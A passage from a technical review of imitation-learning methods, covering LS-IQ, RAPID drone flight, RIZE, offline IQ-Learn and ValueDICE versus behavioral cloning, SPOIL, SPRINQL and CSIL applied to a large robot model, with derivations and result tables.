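A network that learns Q-values from its own estimates of later Q-values can amplify its errors until the values diverge. Fixed rewards make divergence easier to prevent because they limit the range of correct values. At c = 0.5 and γ = 0.99, the rewards are ±2 and any discounted sum of them lies between −200 and 200. LS-IQ clips the target network's outputs to this range. The range doesn't account for entropy bonuses, so one version of the method estimates future entropy with a separate critic.

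A test on the MuJoCo humanoid, where falls are common, separates the effects of clipping and terminal values:

- With both changes, the learner mastered the task, and the Q-values of transitions into a fall approached −200.
- With clipping but a terminal value of zero, some runs failed. Transitions into a fall had average Q-values between −2 and −6. In the failed runs, the Q-values of other transitions were about as low or lower, so falling looked no worse than continuing.
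- With neither change, Q-values grew enormously. Some runs still performed reasonably well, but results varied widely.

The third version is SQIL with symmetric rewards, so replacing rewards of 1 and 0 with ±2 is not enough to stabilize training. Al-Hafez and colleagues ran this test on only one robot because they considered the hopper and walker too easy to show the effects, and episodes on the ant and half-cheetah rarely or never end early.

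### Fixed targets for the expert

Clipping prevents extreme Q-values, but it does not determine their correct level within the allowed range. This is a particular problem for recordings of cyclic movements such as walking, which stop at a time limit without reaching an absorbing state. When γ is close to 1, a large error shared by all the Q-values in such a recording only slightly changes the implied rewards, and therefore the loss. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) mentions normalizing the reward of one anchor action as a different remedy for an undetermined level.

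Al-Hafez and colleagues observe that if every expert transition had a reward of r_max, every demonstrated pair would have a Q-value of Q_max = r_max/(1 − γ). They therefore train the Q-values of demonstrated pairs directly toward Q_max, without using the value of the next state. The learner's transitions keep their ordinary targets, so the loss becomes

½E_ρE[(Q(s,a) − Q_max)²] + ½E_ρ[(Q(s,a) − r_min − γE[V(s')])²].

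The next-state value no longer affects the expert term, which makes training simpler. But every demonstrated action now gets the same high target, Q_max, whatever happens afterwards. If the expert starts a difficult maneuver that the learner usually fails to complete, the first step still gets this target, and only the learner's own failures can lower the estimate.

The change also affects a learner that imitates perfectly. Suppose the expert and the learner both repeat the same action in a single state, with rewards of ±2 and γ = 0.99. In the original regression, the two fixed rewards cancel, so the implied reward is zero. With the fixed target, Q is the average of 200 and −2 + 0.99Q, which gives Q = 196 and an implied reward of 1.96, so successful imitation keeps almost the full expert reward. This may help stability, since SQIL's reward declines as the learner improves. However, the method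 no longer minimizes the χ²-divergence from which Al-Hafez and colleagues started. They acknowledge that fixed targets bias the method toward the expert's data, that they have not measured this bias, and that they can justify the change only intuitively.

ReCOIL's fixed target for the expert's Q-values is a similar heuristic, and its derivation doesn't supply it either.

### Which changes helped

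Al-Hafez and colleagues compared three versions of LS-IQ: one without extra critics, one with an entropy critic, and one that also accounts for the squared-reward penalty. They used ten random seeds and five demonstrations per task, except on the simulated Atlas humanoid robot, where they used 100 demonstrations. The extra critics made little difference. This fits the two-action example, where the corrected and uncorrected policies were almost the same.

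Fixed expert targets helped most. In a separate test with five seeds and five demonstrations, the best versions combined fixed targets with a cap on the entropy bonus in the expert's states. The cap, a running average of the highest entropy in the learner's own states, was most useful on the humanoid, which needed a large entropy weight. The regularization critic mattered little despite having the strongest theoretical basis of the changes, and the one with the weakest basis mattered a lot.

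Al-Hafez and colleagues also tested two versions of IQ-Learn. One calculates the learner's average reward directly from its transitions. The other telescopes that average into values at start states, and treats every visited state as a possible start state. Without telescoping, IQ-Learn performed poorly on the hopper, walker and Atlas, where episodes often end early. They attribute the poor results on the hopper and walker to reward bias, and suggest that telescoping reduces it by lowering the values of all the states the learner visits, including those that lead to a fall. The two versions differ in more than their treatment of falls, so the experiment doesn't isolate this effect.

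In Al-Hafez and colleagues' main comparison, with 1, 5, 10 or 25 demonstrations and five seeds, LS-IQ performed as well as or better than IQ-Learn, SQIL, GAIL and a variant of GAIL. They tuned LS-IQ's penalty strength and entropy weight for each task but used the baselines' published settings on the existing tasks, so part of LS-IQ's advantage could come from tuning.

LS-IQ can also learn from demonstrations that omit the expert's actions. It trains an inverse dynamics model on the learner's own transitions to predict an action from a state and the next state, then uses the model to estimate the expert's actions. Results were close to those with recorded actions. Without telescoping, IQ-Learn's own method for this setting did not converge on any task.

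### Crashes as absorbing states in drone flight

Terminal values matter even more when an episode can end in either success or failure. In *RAPID*, Kim, Bae and colleagues (2025) trained a drone to fly quickly past obstacles, with each episode ending in a crash or at the goal. The policy receives a low-resolution depth image, the drone's speed and orientation, and the direction of the goal. It outputs ten waypoints for the next second of flight.

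The expert was a planning algorithm with access to a map of the obstacles. Kim and colleagues used it to generate about 100,000 short trajectories in 600 simulated environments. RAPID combined these demonstrations with the learner's own flights in the simulator, using a modified form of LS-IQ.

With the usual absorbing-state rewards of ±2, a terminal transition in the expert's data has a target of 200. Kim and colleagues found that high terminal rewards made training unstable, because the drone could receive them even when it was dangerously close to obstacles. They changed the absorbing state's rewards to 0 for the expert and −2 for the learner, so the terminal values became 0 and −200. This removed the bonus for ending an episode but kept the penalty for a crash. The change was not a harmless shift of all the rewards by a constant, because the loss for ordinary steps stayed the same.

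RAPID also calculates terminal values with the formula r_A/(1 − γ) instead of estimating them from the Q-network. Kim and colleagues compared RAPID with cloning, a version of LS-IQ, and AGILE, an existing drone planner based on DAgger. The table shows average progress toward the goal over 30 flights. They give the unit as meters, but the goal was only 60 meters away, so the figures are probably percentages.

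| Method | One tree per 80 m² | One per 50 m² | One per 30 m² | One per 25 m² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning | 48 | 43 | 37 | 24 |
| LS-IQ, modified baseline | 58 | 46 | 33 | 32 |
| AGILE | 81 | 52 | 35 | 30 |
| RAPID | 91 | 85 | 79 | 58 |

RAPID far outperforms the LS-IQ baseline, but that baseline estimates terminal values with the network, while the published LS-IQ calculates them. The lead therefore doesn't measure an improvement over the published method. RAPID also changes the absorbing state's rewards, so the comparison can't separate the effects of the two changes. Because the two systems otherwise share the same network and settings, the results do suggest that the treatment of crashes as a whole makes a big difference.

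The trained policy worked on a real drone without further training, and reached 8.8 meters per second in a dense forest. The drone slowed down before some obstacles, although the demonstrations had a constant speed of 7 meters per second. Kim and colleagues interpret this as evidence that the method captured the intention to avoid collisions. But the drone had crashed during training, and the designers gave each crash a terminal value of −200, so its caution may come partly from that penalty.

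### Learned targets

Fixed rewards treat every expert transition as equally good and use the same scale for every task. RIZE, the method that Karimi and Ebadzadeh derived from IQ-Learn, replaces them with two targets that change during training. One target, λ_E, follows the average implied reward on expert transitions, and the other, λ_π, follows the average on the learner's. The penalty is

c E_ρE[(r̂ − λ_E)²] + c E_ρ[(r̂ − λ_π)²].

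RIZE also estimates the full distribution of future returns instead of only the mean, though the policy still uses the mean.

Karimi and Ebadzadeh state that the learned targets keep rewards bounded, because the best implied reward for this penalty lies between λ_E and λ_π. But the targets follow the implied rewards, and adding the same constant to all the rewards and both targets changes neither the penalty nor the difference between the expert's and the learner's average rewards. The objective therefore doesn't determine the overall level of the rewards, which depends on the starting values and on how quickly the targets move.

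This may explain some of the method's sensitivity. Both targets start positive, at 10 and 5. In tests on the ant, λ_π had to change very slowly because faster updates destabilized training. A poor starting value for it also hurt performance. Raising the entropy weight from 0.05 to 0.5 made the policy collapse, and raising c from 0.1 to 0.6 constrained the rewards too much for the learner to imitate well. When Karimi and Ebadzadeh used a learned target for only one of the two data sources and zero for the other, performance gradually declined.

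With suitable settings, RIZE reached expert performance on the humanoid from three demonstrations. In the same experiments, LS-IQ did worse than IQ-Learn, although Al-Hafez and colleagues had found the reverse on several tasks. Each group used the preferred settings for its own method, and the two groups trained on different expert data and different versions of the simulated robots. It is therefore unclear whether LS-IQ's changes improve IQ-Learn in general or mainly under the conditions its developers tuned it for.

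### How much weight the expert's data should have

LS-IQ divides the penalty equally between expert and learner data. *Provable Benefits of Regularization* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) analyses a related algorithm that learns a separate reward and gives the expert's data a share ω of the squared-reward penalty. This penalty makes the objective curve more sharply, which limits how far sampling noise can move the reward. Errors from a source of data are harder to control if that source has little weight in the penalty, which is a reason to avoid either extreme of ω.

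Their error bound has a factor of (1 + αω)²/(αω) for the expert's data, where α is the strength of the penalty and ω is the weight it gives to that data. The factor for the learner's data is the same, but with 1 − ω in place of ω. At α = 1 and ω = ½, both factors are 4.5. At ω = 0.99, the expert's factor falls slightly to 4.0, but the learner's rises to 102. The bound becomes infinite at ω = 1, which is the expert-only penalty in IQ-Learn's derivation. This is consistent with the instability that led Garg and colleagues to change their code, though an infinite upper bound does not prove that the expert-only penalty will fail.

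For any fixed share between 0 and 1, the error after K episodes with N demonstrations falls roughly as 1/K + 1/N, even for stochastic experts. In the worst case, the error from cloning a stochastic expert falls only as 1/√N. The two rates measure different things, because Zhou and colleagues bound the error in the regularized objective, and a learner can do well on that objective while still earning less than the expert. Their policy step maximizes r plus a multiple of r², the same correction that LS-IQ makes with its regularization critic. The analysis does not cover LS-IQ's fixed expert targets, the change that helped most in the LS-IQ experiments.

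## What Q-based methods add to behavioral cloning without environment access

LS-IQ, RIZE and RAPID all train on data that the learner collects by acting. When the learner has only expert demonstrations, inverse soft Q-learning is much closer to behavioral cloning than its derivation suggests.

### The objective without a penalty

Without a reward penalty, IQ-Learn's objective is the log-likelihood that behavioral cloning maximizes. The flow identity turns the start-state term into E_ρE[V(s) − γV(s')], and the next-state values cancel:

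E_ρE[Q(s,a) − γV(s')] − (1 − γ)E[V(s₀)] = E_ρE[Q(s,a) − V(s)] = E_ρE[log π_Q(a|s)].

Both methods also search the same set of policies, because any policy π that gives every action nonzero probability is the soft-optimal policy for Q = log π.

The objective no longer depends on next states. Shuffling the demonstrated state-action pairs would not change the solution, so this version of IQ-Learn learns nothing from where the expert's actions led. The offline algorithm averages V(s) − γV(s') over the same transitions as the first term, so the γV(s') terms cancel exactly even when recordings end early or skip steps. Apart from incidental effects of training, an offline method can therefore differ from behavioral cloning only through a reward penalty, a restricted class of Q-functions or additional data.

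The χ² penalty does less than one might expect. Suppose the expert always takes the same action a_E in a given state. Pick any policy π that gives these actions some probability, and choose V so that

V(s) = −log π(a_E|s) + γE[V(s')]

in every demonstrated state. If Q = log π + V, the implied reward of each demonstrated pair is log π(a_E|s) + V(s) − γE[V(s')], which is zero. The penalty is then zero too, whichever policy we picked, so it can't favor one policy over another. With a table of Q-values, a deterministic environment and a deterministic expert, IQ-Learn with the χ² penalty has the same solution as cloning. The penalty also sets no lower limit on the Q-values of actions the expert didn't take, and lowering those values always raises the likelihood a little.

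With a stochastic expert, the penalty does change the policy, but it moves the learner away from the expert. This is why IQ-Learn took the first action 83% of the time in the earlier example, while the expert took it 90% of the time. When states are continuous, each recorded state usually appears once, with one action, so a flexible enough network can again bring the penalty close to zero. Offline IQ-Learn's advantage over cloning in Garg and colleagues' control tasks therefore probably comes from how the network generalizes between states. The penalty can influence that generalization because it ties each state's value to the next state's value.

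### A lower bound for every offline method

Li, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking ValueDice*, asked how ValueDICE could have outperformed cloning offline when theory left little room for it. They start from a lower bound that Xu, Li and Yu proved in 2021. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, and an offline algorithm learns from m state-action pairs. Then there is an environment with |S| states and a deterministic expert for which, with high probability, the learner's return falls short of the expert's by at least a constant times

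min(1/(1 − γ), |S|/((1 − γ)²m)).

Cloning needs about |S|/((1 − γ)²ε) pairs to come within ε of the expert, which matches the bound up to logarithmic factors. With 100 states, γ = 0.99 and 100,000 recorded pairs, the second term is 10, out of a maximum return of 100. (An episode supplies roughly 1/(1 − γ) pairs, so the number of demonstrations grows only linearly with the horizon, as Foster and colleagues also found.)

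In the environments used to prove the bound, one wrong action leads to an absorbing state without reward, and the demonstrations don't show the right action for every state, so no offline algorithm can do much better than cloning. Li and colleagues suggest that cloning is also optimal for MuJoCo's walking robots, since a fall resembles that absorbing state. This doesn't follow from the bound, which concerns the worst environment of a given size. A walking robot has regularities that a method could exploit, such as similar states requiring similar actions.

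### ValueDICE re-examined

Li and colleagues prove two restricted results that connect ValueDICE to cloning. If Q is a table and γ is 0, the cloning policy is an optimal solution to ValueDICE's offline objective. If the learner instead minimizes the sum of absolute differences between its occupancy measure and the expert's, with one demonstration and a finite horizon, the cloning policy is the only optimal solution. They expect the same for ValueDICE with γ above 0 but say the proof is technically challenging.

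Part of that gap closes if the recorded data satisfy the flow identity. ValueDICE's objective subtracts log E_ρE[exp x] from the start-state term, where x(s,a) = ν(s,a) − γE[ν(s',a')]. The objective is at most (1 − γ)E[ν(s₀,a₀)] − E_ρE[x], because the logarithm of an average of exponentials is at least the average of the exponents. By the flow identity, this bound equals the average over the expert's states of ν for the learner's actions minus ν for the expert's. If the learner copies the recorded action frequencies in each state, the bound is zero for every ν. No policy can bring the maximum over ν below zero, because ν = 0 always gives zero, so cloning is optimal for any γ.

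The experiments support the same conclusion. With one complete demonstration per robot, Li and colleagues reproduced ValueDICE's lead over cloning, but the cloned policy performed well early in training and then got worse because it overfit. When they added weight decay, a small penalty on the squared network weights, cloning performed about as well as ValueDICE and nearly matched the expert. ValueDICE already regularized its policy network, and it performed poorly without that regularization. Setting γ to 0 removes all information about next states, but ValueDICE still outperformed unregularized cloning on some tasks, so its advantage there can't have come from using information about future states.

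Cloning also did so well because these robots have almost deterministic physics and start from a narrow range of positions. A cloned policy that begins in a recorded state and reproduces each recorded action follows the recorded path, so early mistakes cannot compound. In finite environments, the bound on cloning's shortfall scales as |S|H/m when transitions are deterministic and as |S|H²/m when they are random, where H is the number of steps and m now counts demonstrations. One-demonstration results on MuJoCo therefore overstate how well every offline method works, and Li and colleagues recommend benchmarks with random transitions and more varied starting states.

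Cloning did poorly on the same robots in earlier studies, partly because those studies kept only some steps of each demonstration. A learner can copy every recorded action perfectly and still have no examples of what to do in the skipped states. Li and colleagues tested ValueDICE on ten demonstrations, keeping only every 20th step. ValueDICE failed even though it could act in the environment, while DAC still worked. The researchers attribute the failure to unstable optimization, because DAC uses target networks and ValueDICE doesn't.

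The objective may be another cause. ValueDICE treats every recorded state as a possible start state. In a complete recording, each next state is also the start of the following transition, so the values in the objective nearly cancel, as the flow identity requires. When the demonstrations skip steps, most next states appear nowhere else in them. A learner with a tabular ν and no other data could then improve the objective without limit by raising ν in those states, regardless of the policy. Replay data prevent this, but the expert's transitions could still lose much of their influence.

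### Assumptions about Q-functions instead of experts

Standard guarantees for cloning assume that the expert's policy belongs to a known class, and they get weaker as that class grows. Moulin and colleagues object that human behavior can be inconsistent or depend on things the recorded state omits, so it may not belong to any simple class. SPOIL instead assumes that the class of Q-functions contains the true Q-function of every policy, and it places no restriction on the expert, whose actions can depend on the whole history.

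Its objective, L(π,Q) = E_ρE[Q(s,a) − Σ_a' π(a'|s)Q(s,a')], is IQ-Learn's without entropy or a penalty, so it can differ from cloning only through restrictions on Q. If Q could take any values between −B and B, the maximizing Q would be B for actions the expert takes more often than the learner and −B for the rest. The objective would then equal 2B times the total variation distance between the expert's and learner's action probabilities, averaged over the expert's states, so minimizing it would be cloning with a different loss.

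A linear class asks for much less. Let Q(s,a) = θ·φ(s,a), where φ lists d known features and θ has a limited length. Each round of SPOIL has three steps:

1. Compute g, the average features of the expert's actions minus the average features of the learner's actions in the same states.
2. Set θ to the longest permitted vector in the direction of g. This critic makes the learner look as bad as possible.
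3. Multiply each π(a|s) by exp(ηQ(s,a)), where η is a step size, and normalize.

After K rounds, the algorithm returns the policy from a randomly chosen round. The learner only has to match d averages, which it can do without copying the expert's action in any particular state. Matching these averages is enough because the learner's Q-function is also linear in the features, and L equals the learner's shortfall when Q is that function.

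The guarantee requires optimizing the critic fully against each policy. It doesn't cover AdVIL, an earlier method from Swamy and colleagues with the same objective, because AdVIL updates the policy and critic by simultaneous gradient steps. It also doesn't cover IQ-Learn, which optimizes in the opposite order.

Their error analysis separates the average of L over the K rounds, which falls as 1/√K, from the error of estimating L on limited data. With linear Q-functions, the policy depends only on the sum of the past θ's, which is always d numbers. The policy becomes more complex every round if the Q-functions come from a general class, so the second error grows with K and the method needs more data. The table gives the number of demonstrations needed for a total return within ε of the expert's, omitting constants and most logarithms.

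| Method | Assumption | Demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Cloning with logarithmic loss | A finite policy class Π contains the expert | H² log\|Π\| / ε² |
| SPOIL, linear | Every Q-function is linear in d features | d / ((1 − γ)⁴ε²) |
| SPOIL, general | The class contains every Q-function | log N / ((1 − γ)⁸ε⁴) |

N measures the size of the class of Q-functions. SPOIL's guarantee gets much weaker as the horizon grows. If H is 100 and γ is 0.99, its linear bound is lower than behavioral cloning's only when log|Π| is more than 10,000 times d. These are upper bounds, so the actual difference may be smaller, but the guarantee is mainly useful when the expert is very complicated and the environment is very simple.

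Moulin and colleagues built such a case, a random environment with 500 states, 1,000 actions and only seven features. One expert was a soft-optimal policy with seven parameters. The other was a three-layer neural network trained to imitate the first. SPOIL did well with both, while cloning did much worse with the network expert, even though its policy class contained that expert. But the two experts were meant to behave alike, so cloning with the seven-parameter class might have imitated the second well. The experiment is therefore better evidence that an unnecessarily large policy class hurts cloning than that complicated behavior is hard to clone. Moulin and colleagues add that policies are often simpler than environments, and they expect cloning to do better in those cases.

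SPOIL beat cloning and performed about as well as IQ-Learn on the control tasks, but these results don't test the guarantee directly because the experiments replaced the full critic update with a single gradient step and the policy update with soft Q-learning. The demonstrations also skipped steps, which leaves cloning with the gaps that Li and colleagues describe.

### Assumptions about rewards

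*Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) proves that simple rewards can also help a learner in maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning over a finite number of steps. The learner in this theory can compute the soft-optimal policy π_r for any reward r, which requires knowing the environment or acting in it. Offline methods lack that access, so the theory does not establish how much simple rewards would help them.

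They first relate this problem to maximum likelihood. Let J(r) be the highest expected total of reward and entropy. Inverse reinforcement learning minimizes J(r) minus the expert's average total reward. For a single trajectory, with an entropy weight of 1,

J(r) − Σ_t r(s_t,a_t) + luck = −Σ_t log π_r(a_t|s_t).

For each state reached, including the start state, the luck term adds the state's value minus the value expected beforehand. If an action leads with equal probability to a state of value 10 or one of value 0, reaching the better state contributes 10 − 5 = 5. The equation follows from writing log π_r as Q − V, substituting reward plus expected next value for Q, and summing over the trajectory.

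Luck averages to zero over all possible trajectories, so inverse reinforcement learning and maximum likelihood over rewards have the same solution with unlimited data. In a deterministic environment with a fixed start, luck is always zero and the solutions agree for any dataset. In a random environment, a finite dataset has some luck left over, so the solutions can differ. Inverse reinforcement learning is still a convex problem when the set of rewards is convex, but maximum likelihood generally isn't. The two also agree on any dataset in behavioral cloning, where the reward is log π(a|s), because every soft value is then zero and there is no luck term. The offline IQ-Learn objective becomes the likelihood because it estimates the start-state value from the same sampled transitions, which include the luck.

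For rewards that are linear in d features, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that two errors fall as 1/n in the number of demonstrations n, while earlier bounds for inverse reinforcement learning fell only as 1/√n. The first error is how far the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the expert's and the learner's trajectory distributions exceeds that of the best reward in the class. The second is the squared error in the reward parameters, weighted by how strongly each direction in parameter space affects behavior. The result holds even if no reward in the class explains the expert exactly, but it assumes that different parameters always produce different behavior. A matching lower bound shows that no method can estimate the parameters faster, up to logarithmic factors, when the environment is deterministic and the class contains the expert's reward. With random transitions, the upper and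 lower bounds may differ, and nobody knows whether an efficient algorithm can reach the lower one.

Cloning with a policy class built from d features also has an error of about d/n when the class contains the expert, so the faster rate doesn't put inverse reinforcement learning ahead of cloning. The choice depends on whether the reward or the policy is simpler. In a maze, a one-parameter reward for reaching a goal can produce a policy that varies across thousands of states, so inferring the reward would take far fewer demonstrations than learning the policy. But the learner needs the maze's layout to turn that reward into a policy. The analysis is purely theoretical, and Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour leave tests on practical problems to future work.

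### What ranked suboptimal data adds

An offline learner can use additional data to learn what the expert's demonstrations leave out. ReCOIL uses a second dataset of unknown quality, whereas Hoang, Mai and Varakantham (2024), in *SPRINQL*, assume that the demonstrations are already sorted by skill level. Their method first uses this ranking to train a reference reward r̄(s,a) that gives higher total rewards to trajectories from higher levels. Training uses the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that one trajectory beats another depends on the difference between their totals. For example, a difference of 2 gives the higher-scoring trajectory an 88% chance of winning. A second term in the loss keeps rewards within each level similar.

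SPRINQL then maximizes IQ-Learn's objective on all the levels together. It weights level i by w_i, its average reference reward divided by the sum of those averages, and penalizes the squared difference between the implied reward and r̄. By the same cancellation as before, the matching part of the objective is

Σ_i w_i E_ρi[log π_Q(a|s)],

which is behavioral cloning with weighted datasets. Any benefit beyond weighted cloning has to come from the penalty or from an added term that lowers the Q-values of sampled actions, as in conservative Q-learning.

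Hoang and colleagues also modify the penalty so that the soft-optimal policy remains the best response and the objective stays concave. They expand the square (Q − r̄ − v)², where v is the expected value of the next state, and replace r̄ − Q with zero in the cross term wherever Q exceeds r̄. For non-negative Q-values, this gives a lower bound on the original objective, but the bound can be very loose. Suppose r̄ is 1, Q is 10 and v is 9. The implied reward, Q − v, equals the reference reward r̄, so the original penalty is zero, but the modified penalty is 9² + 9² = 162. The modified penalty discourages Q-functions that add up rewards over many steps, so Q may end up closer to a score for single actions than to a long-term value. Such a Q-function can still produce a good policy.

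In the main tests, each walking robot had 1,000 expert transitions and two suboptimal datasets of 10,000 and 25,000 transitions. Each robot-arm task had 100 expert transitions and suboptimal datasets of 5,000 and 10,000. The two-level tests left out the middle dataset for the walking robots and used one suboptimal dataset of 5,000 for the arm. The table shows normalized returns, with random behavior near 0 and the expert near 100, averaged over five walking robots and four arm tasks. DWBC, described earlier, weights cloning with a classifier.

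| Method | Walking, three levels | Walking, two levels | Arm, three levels | Arm, two levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning, expert data only | 2.6 | – | 6.5 | – |
| IQ-Learn, expert data only | −0.8 | – | 35.6 | – |
| Weighted cloning | 31.9 | 29.4 | 7.0 | 8.0 |
| DemoDICE | 12.1 | 14.2 | 6.6 | 6.9 |
| DWBC | 21.0 | 22.5 | 41.7 | 44.7 |
| SPRINQL | 78.3 | 51.1 | 68.2 | 61.5 |

Weighted cloning is the most informative comparison because it uses the same weights as SPRINQL. On the walking robots, adding the third level raised SPRINQL's average by 27 points and weighted cloning's by less than 3, so the extra transitions alone don't explain the gain. The ranking helps mainly through the reference reward. Removing either the reward penalty or the matching term also lowered performance. With only two levels, SPRINQL still had the best averages, but DWBC scored 87 on the hopper compared with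 SPRINQL's 39.

The low cloning scores need some caution because better-regularized cloning might have narrowed the gap. Li and colleagues nearly matched the expert on walking robots by cloning a single complete demonstration with weight decay, and a full episode is 1,000 transitions long. Hoang and colleagues list no weight decay among their settings. They trained their policies for a million steps and averaged the last ten evaluations, which would lower the score of any method that overfits. However, the two studies used different expert data.

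Hoang and colleagues made the suboptimal data by adding noise to the expert's actions, so skill levels differed only in how noisy the behavior was. Less skilled people may have different habits or misunderstand the task. The method also depends on large suboptimal datasets with clearly identified skill levels, which Hoang and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation.

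## Reading rewards off cloned policies and language models

Since inverse soft Q-learning without a penalty reduces to behavioral cloning, a designer can also clone the expert first and then compute a reward from the cloned policy. The learner can use that reward to train further in the environment, which cloning alone does not allow. *Coherent Soft Imitation Learning* (Watson, Huang and Heess, 2023) presents a version of this method called CSIL.

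### Inverting the policy update

CSIL uses a slightly more general form of entropy regularization. The learner pays a penalty of α log(π(a|s)/p(a|s)) for departing from a prior policy p, which is usually uniform over the actions. The soft-optimal policy is then

π(a|s) = p(a|s) exp((Q(s,a) − V(s))/α), with V(s) = α log Σ_a p(a|s) exp(Q(s,a)/α).

With a uniform prior and α = 1, this is the usual soft-optimal policy, and only the level of V differs. Solving for Q gives Q(s,a) = α log(π(a|s)/p(a|s)) + V(s). Substituting this into the formula for the implied reward yields

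r(s,a) = α log(π(a|s)/p(a|s)) + V(s) − γE[V(s')].

The last two terms are potential shaping, so the log-ratio on its own is a shaped version of r. Watson and colleagues call it the coherent reward:

r̃(s,a) = α log(π(a|s)/p(a|s)).

We can compute r̃ from the cloned policy alone, without next states or a value function. In the earlier two-state example, where the policy goes 55% of the time and stays 45% of the time, r̃ is about 0.10 for going and −0.11 for staying. It is zero in the absorbing state, which has only one action.

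The cloned policy is already optimal for this reward. If every soft value is zero, then Q = r̃. The formula for V then gives α log Σ_a π(a|s) = α log 1 = 0, as assumed, and the soft-optimal policy is p × π/p = π. This argument works for any policy, including a bad clone, so it doesn't show whether the clone resembles the expert.

It also means that training on r̃ with the same penalty weight would leave the cloned policy unchanged. CSIL therefore trains with a smaller weight, β, so that the reward influences the learned policy more strongly than it did the clone.

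### Why the policy must return to the prior

The coherent reward in a state, averaged over the policy's own actions, is α times the Kullback–Leibler divergence from π to p. This average is never negative and is largest where the policy is most confident. Confidence is a useful signal in states the expert visited, but a neural network can also be confident in states for which it has no data.

Suppose the car can be on or off the road, with γ = 0.9 and α = 1, and the cloned policy follows the road 90% of the time. Following then has a reward of log(0.9/0.5) = 0.59, and swerving has a reward of −1.61. If the policy chooses evenly between its two actions off the road, both have a reward of zero. With β close to zero, following the road forever is worth 5.9. From off the road, returning is worth 5.3 and drifting for one more step first is worth 4.8, so the learner returns at once.

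Now suppose the clone extrapolates badly and drifts 99% of the time when off the road. Drifting then earns 0.68 per step, or 6.8 in total, while returning earns −3.9 on the first step and 1.4 in total. The learner stays off the road because the clone assigned a high probability to drifting in a state that was missing from its training data.

A tabular policy can keep the prior wherever there are no data. Standard networks for continuous actions don't do this, and often drift toward the most extreme actions there. Watson and colleagues use a wide final layer with a periodic activation function, which approximates a stationary Gaussian process. Far from the data, the model's predictions return to roughly the same default distribution.

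They also prove that cloning with a penalty for departing from the prior maximizes a lower bound on an inverse reinforcement learning objective, but the bound holds only if the expert's policy belongs to the model class. The penalty partly replaces the comparison between expert and learner that adversarial methods use.

The practical algorithm differs from the derivation in several ways. Watson and colleagues found the log-ratio not flexible enough to be the Q-function during further training, so they train a separate network. Regularizing toward the uniform prior made policies diverge, so they regularize toward the cloned policy instead. The clone is then no longer exactly optimal for its own reward, because any action with an above-average Q-value gains probability. They also refine the reward against the learner's own data, which brings back a mild form of adversarial training.

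### How CSIL performed

Watson and colleagues first tested CSIL in small grid worlds with known dynamics, where they could leave out these approximations. One world had many start states and four goals, and the other had one start, one goal and one forbidden state. They trained each learner without wind, then added a wind that pushed it off course. The table shows average scores.

| Method | Four goals, calm | Four goals, windy | One goal, calm | One goal, windy |
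|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning | 0.200 | 0.086 | 1.237 | 0.002 |
| Fixed classifier reward | 0.249 | 0.103 | 1.237 | 0.044 |
| GAIL | 0.253 | 0.105 | 1.237 | 0.043 |
| IQ-Learn | 0.244 | 0.104 | 1.237 | 0.002 |
| CSIL | 0.257 | 0.107 | 1.237 | 0.044 |
| Expert | 0.266 | 0.123 | 1.237 | 0.052 |

The methods differed most clearly in the one-goal world. Cloning and IQ-Learn matched the expert there until the wind pushed them off the demonstrated path, while CSIL had learned to return to it. A reward from a classifier did equally well there, so the benefit came from having a fixed reward that favors the expert's states, and the log-ratio is only one way to get such a reward.

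On the MuJoCo walking robots with environment access, CSIL roughly matched the best of five other methods. Its advantage was larger on tasks using a simulated robot hand with 27 dimensions of movement, where adversarial methods performed poorly and CSIL matched or outperformed cloning. Watson and colleagues also tried starting IQ-Learn from a cloned policy, but it quickly unlearned the cloned behavior because its Q-function started from random values and gave the policy misleading updates. They report each method's best performance during training, so the comparison doesn't show how well each would keep performing if training continued.

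Results were weaker with a fixed dataset instead of environment access. No method solved the walking tasks with few demonstrations, although SMODICE and DemoDICE performed strongly in that range. CSIL improved more as demonstrations increased, partly because its initial cloned policy got better.

For tasks with a goal, Watson and colleagues also subtracted an upper bound from the coherent reward to make it always negative. The reward is otherwise mostly positive near the demonstrations, so a robot could collect more of it by hovering near the goal than by finishing. This is the survival bias that LS-IQ addresses. With this change and up to 200 human demonstrations, CSIL solved three manipulation tasks from measurements of the objects' positions. From camera images, it matched carefully tuned cloning on the simpler tasks but failed on the hardest, fitting a square nut onto a peg, where its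 initial clone had also failed.

### Improving a large robot model

In *Coherent Off-Policy Improvement of Large Behavior Models with Learned Rewards*, Scherer, Watson and colleagues (2026) apply CSIL to pi-0.5, a robot model with billions of parameters that maps camera images and instructions to movements. Its developers trained it by imitation, so it can fail when small errors lead it into unfamiliar situations. Updating the whole model by reinforcement learning would take too much computation.

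Scherer and colleagues instead freeze pi-0.5 after training it on the task's demonstrations. They clone a much smaller policy from the same demonstrations and compute the coherent reward from it. The robot executes the average of the two models' actions, and only the small policy continues to learn. In most earlier work, the small policy learns to output a correction to the large model's action. A policy cloned to output corrections mainly captures the large model's prediction errors, so its log-ratio is worse at distinguishing expert behavior from other behavior.

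The new version, CSIL++, also has larger image encoders and normalization layers that keep the network weights from growing too large. Scherer and colleagues tested it on six simulated manipulation tasks, with 200 demonstrations per task, 500,000 steps of practice and five random seeds. The table gives the median cumulative regret, which measures how far the success rate fell short of 100% over all of training. A score of 0 means every attempt succeeded, and 5 means none did. ResFit and XQC learn from a task-success signal instead of a learned reward.

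| Method | Square | Coffee | Mug cleanup | Threading | Nut assembly | Hammer cleanup |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| pi-0.5 alone | 0.80 | 1.10 | 1.60 | 4.30 | 3.90 | 0.10 |
| pi-0.5, 2,000 demonstrations | – | 0.50 | 1.20 | 4.90 | 2.30 | 0.00 |
| ResFit | 0.64 | 0.17 | 0.73 | 4.90 | 4.93 | 0.04 |
| XQC, averaged actions | 1.79 | 3.12 | 4.12 | 4.83 | 4.93 | 3.54 |
| CSIL++, corrections | 0.58 | 0.94 | 1.56 | 0.71 | 3.83 | 0.04 |
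| CSIL++, averaged actions | 0.29 | 0.24 | 1.06 | 1.04 | 3.60 | 0.03 |

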